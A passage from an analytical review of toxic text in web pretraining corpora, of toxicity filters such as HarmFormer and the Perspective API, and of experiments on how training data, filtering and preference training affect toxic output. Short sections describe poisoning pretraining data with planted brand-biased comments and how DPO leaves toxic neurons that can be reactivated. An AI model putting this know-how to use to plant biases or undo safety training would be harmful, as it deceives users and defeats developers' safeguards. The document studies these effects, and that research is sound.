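| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| All harms together | 0.83 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer's column measures how well it copies GPT-4o, not how often it is right. On self-inflicted harm it copies well, with an F1 of 0.88. But when the experts checked GPT-4o's own toxic labels in that category, they rejected about four in ten, so HarmFormer has probably learned to repeat those mistakes. (The experts had only 12 toxic pages about self-harm, so the four in ten is very rough.)

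HarmFormer does worst on hate and violence, where it finds 44 percent of the pages that GPT-4o labeled toxic. Most of its false alarms are what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages. A news story about a racist speech and a supporter's blog post may quote the same passages at length and differ only in a few sentences of neutral or approving comment. GPT-4o confuses such pages too, so some of the labels HarmFormer learned from were wrong. Pornography is probably easier because its vocabulary is distinctive and few critics reproduce it at length.

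These errors weaken the main argument for the topical label, which was that it would protect pages like the news story. Mendu and colleagues' accuracy tables also cover only the toxic label, so they don't show how many topical pages the filter would keep.

### What happens in a million pages

On a real corpus, the share of pages deleted by HarmFormer that are actually toxic would almost certainly be lower than 88 percent, its overall precision on the test set. Mendu and colleagues had discarded most of the safe pages before training and testing, so the test set, like Jigsaw's calibration set, contained far more toxic text than the web does.

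Suppose a developer runs HarmFormer on a million pages and 41,000 of them are toxic, the same share that Mendu and colleagues measured in Common Crawl. HarmFormer's overall recall is 0.81, so it removes 33,210 toxic pages and misses 7,790. The number of non-toxic pages it removes depends on how often it flags them by mistake. Mendu and colleagues don't give that rate for a normal mix of pages, so the rates of 1 and 5 percent below are assumptions.

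| | 1 percent of other pages flagged | 5 percent of other pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages removed | 33,210 | 33,210 |
| Other pages removed | 9,590 | 47,950 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 78 percent | 41 percent |

With a 5 percent error rate, most of the pages the filter deletes aren't toxic. In the example, it wrongly deletes about 48,000 of the 959,000 non-toxic pages, more than the number of toxic pages it catches.

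Both assumptions are plausible. If a third of the pages in the rebalanced test set were toxic, a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 would mean that HarmFormer flagged about 5.5 percent of the non-toxic pages. The true rate on raw web pages is probably lower, since many of them are shops and other easy cases. But Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had collected for testing moderation tools, and the results imply that it flagged about 21 percent of the harmless ones. The Perspective API flagged about 5 percent of them but missed far more of the toxic texts. Because these texts are short and may be unusually hard to classify, 21 percent is not a reliable estimate for web pages, but it suggests that the rate there could be higher than 5.5 percent.

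The mistakes also won't fall evenly on all pages. About 34,000 of the million pages in the example would be topical. If HarmFormer wrongly flagged 1 percent of the non-toxic pages and all of these were topical, it would delete 28 percent of the topical pages. That is the worst case, but the trouble with news reports suggests that real errors would also fall disproportionately on topical pages.

Filtering would still cut the toxic share of the corpus from 4.1 percent to about 0.8 percent under either assumption. A developer with plenty of text may accept the loss of 48,000 harmless pages in a million, especially if thousands of similar pages remain. The loss matters more if those pages are most of what the corpus has on some subject.

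### How much harmful text the corpora contain

Common Crawl leaves hate speech in its archive so that researchers can study it, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb to see how much harmful text remains after dataset makers filter the crawl.

| Percent of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
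|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| **All toxic** | **4.1** | **2.1** | **3.9** |
| **All topical** | **3.4** | **6.8** | **10.6** |

FineWeb, the most recent of the three, has almost the same share of toxic pages as the raw crawl. If those pages are of average length, they contain nearly 600 billion of its 15 trillion tokens.

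The existing filters seem to have worked mainly on pornography. Sexual content falls from 2.2 percent of the raw Common Crawl to 0.5 percent of C4 and 0.9 percent of FineWeb, but hate and ideological harm take up a slightly larger share of both filtered corpora than of the crawl. The four non-sexual categories add up to about 2.1 percent of Common Crawl and 3.4 percent of FineWeb.

Harmful pages can take up a larger share of FineWeb without its developers having added any, because removing harmless pages increases the share of everything left. Mendu and colleagues sorted the pages by subject and found more shopping sites in the raw crawl and more news, health and law in C4 and FineWeb. Those subjects produce a lot of topical text, and health pages may also bring in bad advice about extreme dieting. The topical share therefore triples from Common Crawl to FineWeb, which has nearly three topical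 pages for every toxic one. A filter that often mistakes topical text for toxic text would do more damage in FineWeb than in the raw crawl.

An older study, *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), found something similar with a different method. It used a quality filter to divide 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 Common Crawl snapshot into three equal groups by how closely their language resembled a source such as Wikipedia. Pages with at least ten terms from a list of sexual phrases made up 1.98 percent of the least similar group and 0.08 percent of the most similar. Hate speech, as measured by one of the study's classifiers, was about equally common in both, at 5.66 and 5.77 percent.

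### Why the estimates differ

Luccioni and Viviano's figures for hate speech are more than 20 times the 0.2 percent that Mendu and colleagues reported for toxic hate and violence. Other audits disagree just as much. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied a classifier and a word list to ten corpora. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, applied the Perspective API to samples of the training text.

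| Study | Text | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Language Models* | Gopher's training text | Passage scores at least 0.5 on Perspective | 0.8 percent |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl | GPT-4o labels the page toxic for any harm | 4.1 percent |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | Page has at least one term from a hate list | 17.8 percent |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | Page has at least ten such terms | 1.2 percent |
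| *What's In My Big Data?* | C4 | Classifier flags at least one sentence | 5.8 percent |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | C4 | Page has at least one term from a word list | 0.01 percent |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | Scientific papers | Paper has at least one term from the same list | 17 percent |

Much of the variation comes from what counts as a hit. Luccioni and Viviano's word list flags between 1.2 and 17.8 percent of the same set of pages, depending on how many matches they require. They settled on three matches, which gives 6.4 percent, because single matches are often innocent. Their two hate speech classifiers gave similar figures, 4.0 and 5.2 percent, but the methods often flagged different pages. One of the classifiers picked up many pornographic pages with violent references to ethnic groups, which Mendu and colleagues might have counted under sexual content.

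Longer documents are also more likely to be flagged, because *What's In My Big Data?* counts a whole document as toxic if one sentence is flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand, it will flag about 5.8 percent of harmless pages with 60 sentences each. This may partly explain why scientific papers, which are long, look worse than web pages on the word list. C4 scores only 0.01 percent because its own blocklist contained many of the same words, so the low score is little evidence of how much other harmful text it contains.

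A word list flags a page on the history of lynching as well as one that calls for a lynching. Mendu and colleagues label another 1.2 percent of Common Crawl pages topical for hate and violence, six times the share they label toxic. Older methods would have counted many of these topical pages as hate speech.

Finally, every classifier makes mistakes, and when harmful pages are rare the mistakes can change the estimate a lot:

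measured share = recall × true share + error rate × (1 − true share)

The estimate depends on the error rate, meaning the share of non-toxic pages that the classifier wrongly flags. GPT-4o has a recall of 0.79 and flagged 4.1 percent of Common Crawl pages as toxic. If it never flags a non-toxic page, the true share is 5.2 percent. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of them, the true share is only 2.7 percent. Sampling error is small by comparison, because the sample contains a million pages. It seems reasonable to conclude that a few percent of web pages are harmful by Mendu and colleagues' definition, but the difference between FineWeb's 3.9 percent and Common Crawl's 4.1 percent is too small to support any conclusion.

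Agreeing on a method would at least make corpora comparable. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose publishing a "data safety report card" with every new dataset. Theirs gives the distribution of harm scores, from 0 to 5, in a sample of FineWeb and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens in each of 14 categories. They too relied on a language model's labels, so a shared standard would also repeat one model's mistakes across corpora.

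### Searching a whole corpus

All these figures come from samples, which can miss a small cluster of very harmful pages. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) instead built a searchable index of the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. The index covers about 1.5 terabytes of text. They also searched three of the 95 parts of an English collection of pages selected as educational.

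An index is very good for checking whether a particular text is in the corpus, but it can't be used on its own to measure what share of pages are harmful. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages promoting the claim, pages debunking it and news about court cases. A search for "transtrenders", a derogatory word for some transgender people, also turned up an investment firm called Transtrend. A person or a classifier still has to sort the results, which brings back the earlier problems.

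Mendu and colleagues looked only at English pages, and they acknowledge that their taxonomy ignores harms specific to a culture. Their example is a page recommending head massages, which could offend people who regard the head as sacred. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. They found polluted text in many of the corpora, in very different amounts, and the pollution in the crawl changed over time. A filter that worked on the 2021 snapshot could therefore miss much of the pollution in the latest one.

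Some developers filter without estimating what share of documents is harmful. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a filter that removes the 5 percent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. This is simple, but 5 percent probably isn't the right amount for every language. If 2 percent of the documents in a language are toxic, at least three-fifths of those removed are not toxic. The filter misses at least three-eighths of the toxic documents if they make up 8 percent of the total.

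### HAVOC: how models continue harmful web text

Mendu and colleagues also built a test, HAVOC, to measure how models respond to text like this. They took 10,376 short passages from the labeled pages and cut each one where a model seemed most likely to continue with something toxic. A model then continued the first part, the prefix, for up to 200 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. GPT-4o labeled the prefix alone, then the prefix and continuation together.

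*Towards Safer Pretraining* tested six base models released in 2024, from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's 7B families. On average, 26.7 percent of their outputs were toxic. The figure was 76 percent after toxic prefixes, 12 percent after safe or topical ones, and just under 10 percent after safe ones alone. In the conference version, the 12 percent covers topical prefixes only.

The 76 percent is hard to interpret because GPT-4o labeled the prefix and the continuation together, so a toxic prefix could make the whole text toxic even if the model added something harmless. The 12 percent is more informative, since in those cases the continuation had to turn an acceptable passage into a toxic one. But some of those labels look wrong. In one published example, GPT-4o gave the toxic label to a text whose prefix praises a doctor for being thoughtful and whose continuation adds that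 the doctor lacked the "I know everything" attitude of some others and took time to explain things.

The overall 26.7 percent also depends on which passages the researchers chose and where they cut them, so it isn't a rate for ordinary use. It doesn't describe current chatbots either, because they are far more capable and have been through post-training. Still, HAVOC suggests that base models often continue in the direction of the text they receive, as expected from how they learn.

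All six models had similar rates, which Mendu and colleagues took as a sign that cleaner training data could help. That doesn't follow from the test, because they didn't compare models trained on cleaner and dirtier versions of the same data. They left training on filtered text for future work, so their results don't show whether filtering with HarmFormer would make a model safer.

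## Toxic continuations of ordinary prompts

Testing whether toxic training text makes a model write toxic text requires changing the text and training the model again. Researchers did this in two early papers. Gehman and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 extra training on either clean or toxic documents. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models from scratch at DeepMind on filtered versions of C4. These models are tiny by current standards, but in 2026 researchers were still using the prompts from the 2020 paper.

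### Where the prompts came from

Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from OpenWebText, a public recreation of the WebText corpus used to train GPT-2. They scored sentences for toxicity with the Perspective API and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, since a random sample would have contained very few toxic ones. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. The final dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, has 21,744 toxic prompts, which score at least 0.5, and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

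The non-toxic prompts are less ordinary than they sound. At least a third of them must be the beginnings of toxic sentences, since half of the full sentences scored above 0.5 but only about 22,000 of the prompts did. Some of the prompts that most reliably produced toxic text stop after words like "full of", where an insult is an obvious continuation. A model would probably produce toxic text less often if the prompts came from sentences picked at random from the web.

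### Five models, with and without a prompt

The researchers tested three OpenAI models and CTRL, a model that takes a label for the kind of text it should write. They ran CTRL once with its web links label and once with its Wikipedia label. The table gives the toxicity probability for each OpenAI model and each CTRL label over 25 continuations per prompt.

| Model | Training text | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
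|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 (small) | WebText | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | Mostly web text, with books and Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web label | Mixed sources | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | The same | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The models also generated toxic text without a prompt. Each produced 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens, starting only from a marker for the beginning of a text. The most toxic passage in a batch of 100 from GPT-2 scored 0.65 on average, and the other models also exceeded 0.5 within 100 passages.

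GPT-1 reached high toxicity scores fastest, and its corpus of books also contained a lot of toxic text. GPT-3 was about as toxic as GPT-2 despite being roughly 1,500 times larger. Gehman and colleagues thought this might be because OpenAI had designed the two training sets to be similar. Their explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in size and design, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the data. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a test in 17 languages, found that larger base models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones from the same family.

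The two versions of CTRL are the same model with different labels in front of the text, as the set-up described by Gehman and colleagues (2020) makes clear. Yet they discuss the Wikipedia version as if its developers had trained it only on Wikipedia, and they treat its cleaner unprompted writing as a sign that models acquire toxicity from their data. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) repeats the argument. The result shows that a label can steer a model towards a cleaner style, but it is little evidence of what a model trained only on Wikipedia would write.

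### Pages from banned forums

Gehman and colleagues then looked for toxic text in the training data. By their measure, 2.1 percent of the documents in OpenWebText were toxic and 4.3 percent of those in WebText, even though OpenAI had blocked links from a list of offensive Reddit forums.

Both corpora consist of pages linked on Reddit, so the researchers could trace many OpenWebText pages to particular forums. About 212,000 pages, or 3 percent, came from links on forums that Reddit had banned or "quarantined" (restricted). By matching the two corpora, the researchers found that GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 pages shared on The_Donald, a quarantined forum, and 4,000 shared on WhiteRights, a banned one. The true numbers are probably higher, because they could trace only the WebText pages that were also in OpenWebText. The pages were ones that forum members linked to, not their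 own posts, and some were news articles. Still, pages shared on such forums had higher toxicity scores than pages shared elsewhere.

None of this proves that the toxic pages caused the toxic output. Much better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 OpenWebText documents, using non-toxic ones for one copy of the model and toxic ones for another.

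| Toxicity probability | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| After extra non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| After extra toxic text | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The two copies started out identical, so the documents must account for nearly all of the difference. But clean text only reduced the behavior. Given 25 attempts at continuing a non-toxic prompt, the cleaner copy still wrote something toxic about a quarter of the time. If every attempt carried the same risk, the rate would be about 1 percent per attempt, down from 2.6 percent.

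Gehman and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 might have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples might be unusually hard to unlearn. A more mundane explanation is that 150,000 documents are few compared with the 8 million in WebText. The experiment shows that a small amount of clean text doesn't undo the original training, but a larger amount might do better. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs from GPT-2's output achieved much less, lowering the figure for non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.43.

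### Training on filtered text from the start

Welbl and colleagues removed toxic text before training so that a model would not have to unlearn it. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on filtered versions, which left out documents that the Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for toxicity, respectively.

| Highest score kept | Documents left | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss on clean text | Loss on toxic text |
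|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 percent | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85 percent | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57 percent | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22 percent | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Continuations of prompts became less toxic each time the filter got stricter, which is strong evidence that training data affects toxic output. But the filters deleted a lot of text. Only 0.6 percent of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, the usual threshold for toxicity, and even the mildest filter deleted about 25 times that many. The strictest filter deleted more than three-quarters of the corpus, and the model still sometimes wrote text that the classifier labeled toxic. This may be because a long page can contain an insult and still have a low overall score.

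The same classifier chose the training text and graded the output, so the drop could partly reflect the classifier's peculiarities. Ngo and colleagues at Cohere instead wrote short hateful statements and used a language model to calculate how likely each one was as a continuation of each page. They then deleted the pages where a statement was too likely. A model trained on the remaining 96.3 percent of the corpus scored lower on the Perspective API than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with a word list. This suggests that the effect isn't just a product of using one classifier twice. Their filter wasn't very precise, however. Colleagues who checked a sample of the pages selected for removal judged 9 percent harmful and 83 percent harmless.

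Filtering the output worked better than filtering the corpus, at least by the automatic measures. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, scored them with a separate classifier, and kept the first to score below a very low threshold, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. This cut toxicity probability to 0.31 after toxic prompts and 0.05 after non-toxic ones, without retraining the model. Adding the strictest training-data filter lowered these figures to 0.08 and 0.01.

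### Who pays for the filtering

Filtering made the models worse at predicting text. On clean documents, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 16 percent less probability. On toxic documents, the loss rose by 0.90 and the probability fell by about 59 percent. A model trained without abusive text is expected to predict it badly, and many developers wouldn't mind. But accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, also fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. On C4 as a whole, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

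Some of this damage may come from training on a smaller and narrower corpus, whatever the deleted pages contained. Welbl and colleagues saw no signs of overfitting to the smaller datasets, but that doesn't rule out a loss of variety.

The damage was also greater for some groups than for others. The researchers compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same sentences, so that text that was already hard to predict wouldn't distort the result. In Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than those about European Americans.

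Filtering worsened the model's predictions more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English. Other filters also tend to remove AAE. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting AAE, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 for white-aligned English. An earlier audit found that AAE made up only 0.07 percent of C4 documents, so the model had little AAE to learn from even before filtering.

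Small differences in loss don't prove that a filter is fair. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of what the model writes, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most:

ln(1/ε) / n

If the filter accepts one sample in a hundred and the document has 100 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 0.046. That limit holds even if the classifier flags every mention of an actress. So the increases for women and minority groups are a warning sign, but a filter with no such increases could still be badly biased.

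### When people disagree with the classifier

Human raters also judged the models less toxic after filtering. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model, and they generally rated models with lower Perspective API scores as less toxic. The raters often disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 across all the models).

People disagreed with the classifier most about high-scoring text from the heavily filtered models. They judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the filtering got stronger. After the strongest measures, they judged most of these continuations non-toxic. Among the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

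Filters on web pages have the same problem. When real abuse is rare, mistakes make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, so the 0.17 in the table above probably overstates how toxic the filtered model still was. Lowering the score further might mostly teach a model to avoid the word "gay".

A similar problem appeared with tweets as prompts. According to the Perspective API, the most heavily filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after AAE tweets and 0.14 after white-aligned ones. Human raters gave its continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

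### Three routes from training text to output

Toxic training text can reach a model's output in at least three ways, which differ in how well filtering works against them and how strong the evidence for them is.

The best-supported explanation for toxic continuations is that models imitate frequent patterns in their training data, such as common insults. The evidence is that models wrote toxic passages even without a prompt, that extra training on clean text lowered toxicity while extra training on toxic text raised it, and that toxicity fell as DeepMind's filters got stricter. Deleting toxic pages reduces this imitation because it makes the patterns rarer.

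A model can also continue a toxic context, since it has learned that abuse tends to follow abuse. Every model that the two teams tested was more toxic after toxic prompts than after non-toxic ones. For the most heavily filtered model, the toxicity probability was 0.41 after toxic prompts and 0.17 after non-toxic ones. Filtering reduces this effect, as the fall from 0.87 to 0.41 shows, but it can't stop users from supplying the toxic context themselves. Gehman and colleagues also found that some of the prompts that led every model to produce toxic text were innocuous but contained an opening quotation mark, perhaps because people in news stories and novels often say things that the writer wouldn't.

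The third route is memorisation, in which the model repeats a particular passage. Models memorise some text, including private details, but there is little evidence that this explains much of their toxic output. Gehman and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training text of the OLMo models for exact matches with their output. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which the tool matched an answer about harassment on internet forums to phrases in the training text, and calls such answers "rote regurgitations". That description is too strong because, as Liu and colleagues warn, a match doesn't show that the matching document caused the output, and a short phrase may appear on thousands of pages.

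*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) offers firmer evidence that individual documents leave traces. It compared OLMo 2 models that had seen certain documents with control models that hadn't, and still found a difference after post-training. For documents the model had seen only once, about nine-tenths of the raw effect remained. But these were ordinary documents, and a model can retain a detectable trace of a page without being able to recite it.

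### What preference training leaves behind

The 2020 and 2021 experiments tested only base models. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of a medium-sized GPT-2 to see how post-training affects toxic behavior.

Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 units called neurons. A neuron compares the model's current internal state, x, with its own "key" vector, k. The better they match, the more strongly the neuron adds its "value" vector, v, to the state:

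added to the state = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here σ is a function that keeps the strength close to zero when the key and the state don't match. Each value vector makes certain words more likely, and Lee and colleagues found some that promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's state reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

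They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that makes the preferred text in a pair more likely. Each pair consisted of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors were almost unchanged. Small adjustments across many layers had moved the model's internal state away from the keys that activate them. When the researchers multiplied the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

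Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that DPO works only partly by teaching a model to bypass its toxic neurons without removing them. They tested GPT-2 and three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In each original model, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to the levels seen after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect, with the highest figure for GPT-2. Most of the effect came from small changes spread across all the neurons, including some that push the model away from toxic words. DPO again hardly changed the weights, which fits the idea that the original abilities remain. But newer models may not have a handful of neurons that would bring the toxicity back.

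*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that post-trained models quickly moved back towards what they had learned in pretraining when researchers fine-tuned them in the opposite direction, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones.

### Do the effects of pretraining data last?

A toxic ability may not matter much if it rarely affects what users see. To measure how much of an effect survives post-training, researchers need to change the pretraining data and then give every model the same post-training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, while studying whether people could bias future models by posting comments on websites. They mixed in short texts that favored one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens. They then measured how often the model gave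 the favored one a higher probability as the answer.

| Parameters | Increase in the base model | Increase after instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40 percent |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28 percent |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25 percent |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4 percent |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14 percent |

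Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, removed most of the bias, especially in the two larger models. The remaining effects there could be noise, since each pair of rivals had only 20 test items. With a tenth as many biased texts, the effect was smaller to begin with, but a larger share of it remained after tuning, 58 percent at 65 million parameters and 18 percent at 1.3 billion. More importantly, the experiment measured preferences between named companies and products, not toxicity. A tendency to produce insults might be easier to train away, because post-training data often targets abuse directly and rarely addresses brand preferences.

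Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a more durable effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems until these made up about 1 percent of the pretraining data, ten times the largest share in the comments experiment. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in invented situations. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added documents chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data.

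A model pretrained on extra documents about badly behaved AI started out worse than the ordinary one but ended up better after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behavior in pretraining may make that behavior easier to correct later. These tests weren't about toxicity either, but they are a reason not to assume that dirtier pretraining data always leads to a worse finished model.

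### Toxicity in newer models

Post-trained models generally write less toxic text than base models. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* found this for both instruction tuning and preference training, and the choice of preference method made no difference. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also found Mistral 7B Instruct less toxic than its base version. In that study, non-toxic prompts mostly produced non-toxic text, but all the tested models still gave toxic responses to toxic prompts.

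Deliberately difficult prompts can produce high rates of toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, and counted 34 to 40 percent of the responses from four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 instruction models as toxic. These rates come from a stress test of models from 2024, so they don't measure how often users see abuse.

Later stages of post-training can also undo some of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary instruction models with versions trained further to reason step by step. They tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

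| Type of model | Toxicity score with neutral instructions | Toxicity score when told not to be toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction models | 17.7 percent | 13.5 percent |
| Reasoning learned from a stronger model (distillation) | 20.3 percent | 13.8 percent |
| Reasoning learned through rewards (reinforcement learning) | 31.4 percent | 20.9 percent |
| Reasoning learned from worked examples (fine-tuning) | 41.9 percent | 40.9 percent |

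The increase fits the idea that post-training hides toxic behavior without removing it. But the models fine-tuned on worked examples also had near-zero accuracy on questions about the news and refused most of them, so the extra training may have damaged the models. Kini and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, so their results don't show whether cleaner data would have prevented the problem. They also found no toxicity results in the published reports on several prominent reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although both reports covered safety and bias.

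Tests for harmful answers show a similar pattern in Olmo 3, a recent open model. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers to 35.4 percent of AILuminate prompts. The finished instruction model did so for 9.8 percent and the reasoning model for 15.3 percent. In both versions, instruction tuning lowered the rate, but preference training then raised it.

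Stereotypes may be harder to shift than unsafe answers. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used CrowS-Pairs to measure stereotyping in a small OLMo 2 model during post-training. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to similar ones without the stereotype, and a score of 0.5 means no preference. The model scored 0.591 after instruction tuning, 0.599 after preference training and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning.

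## Models trained with and without toxicity filters: the 28-model experiment

Filtering made Welbl and colleagues' models worse at predicting text, but developers can't tell from a higher loss how well a model will answer questions or recognize abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested both abilities in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, in what they believed was the largest published study of its kind.

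### One change at a time

Each model was trained on a version of C4 or the Pile that differed from the baseline in one way, such as the year of the text, the sources or the filter. The researchers did not apply C4's usual blocklist, so their baseline included pages that Google had removed from the original C4.

The toxicity filters removed documents whose Perspective API score was above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. An inverse filter removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06, which slightly increased the proportion of toxic text in the corpus without adding any.

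The quality filters used a classifier that Google had built for two earlier models, GLaM and PaLM. It scores text near 0 if it resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and near 1 if it doesn't. The researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold of 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7, and again tried an inverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest scores.

Every model trained for 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens. Filtering therefore reduced the variety of text but not the length of training, and a model with a smaller corpus trained on the remaining pages more often.

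Base models of this size follow instructions poorly, so the researchers fine-tuned each one before most of the tests. For question answering, they fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions and tested it on about 30 datasets, with material ranging from Wikipedia to biomedicine. For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned and tested it on three collections of labeled offensive text. Because all the models received the same fine-tuning, any systematic difference between them should come from pretraining.

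The researchers measured toxic generation without fine-tuning the models. They used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a second set mentioning gender, race or religion, and applied the usual Perspective API threshold of 0.5.

### What the toxicity filters did

The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Version of C4 | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
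|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92 percent | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| No filter | 100 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98 percent | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95 percent | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86 percent | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76 percent | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61 percent | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |

The 0.5 threshold removed 24 percent of the text, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6 percent of C4 documents scored that high. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without the blocklist, which probably explains much of the gap. When they applied the list as a separate filter, it removed 21 percent of their C4 and cut toxic generation by 25.6 percent.

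The strictest filter lowered toxicity probability from 0.85 to 0.55 after toxic prompts and from 0.42 to 0.20 after non-toxic ones. As in the earlier experiments, the same classifier filtered the training text and scored the output. The filters worked less well on the Pile, where the strictest one removed 40 percent of the text and cut toxic generation by 31 percent.

The results for toxicity identification avoid this circularity because the labels come from other sources. The score is the chance, in percent, that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. Filtering lowered the score most on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers. On one of its two test sets, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6. On the other two collections, the score fell by less than two points.

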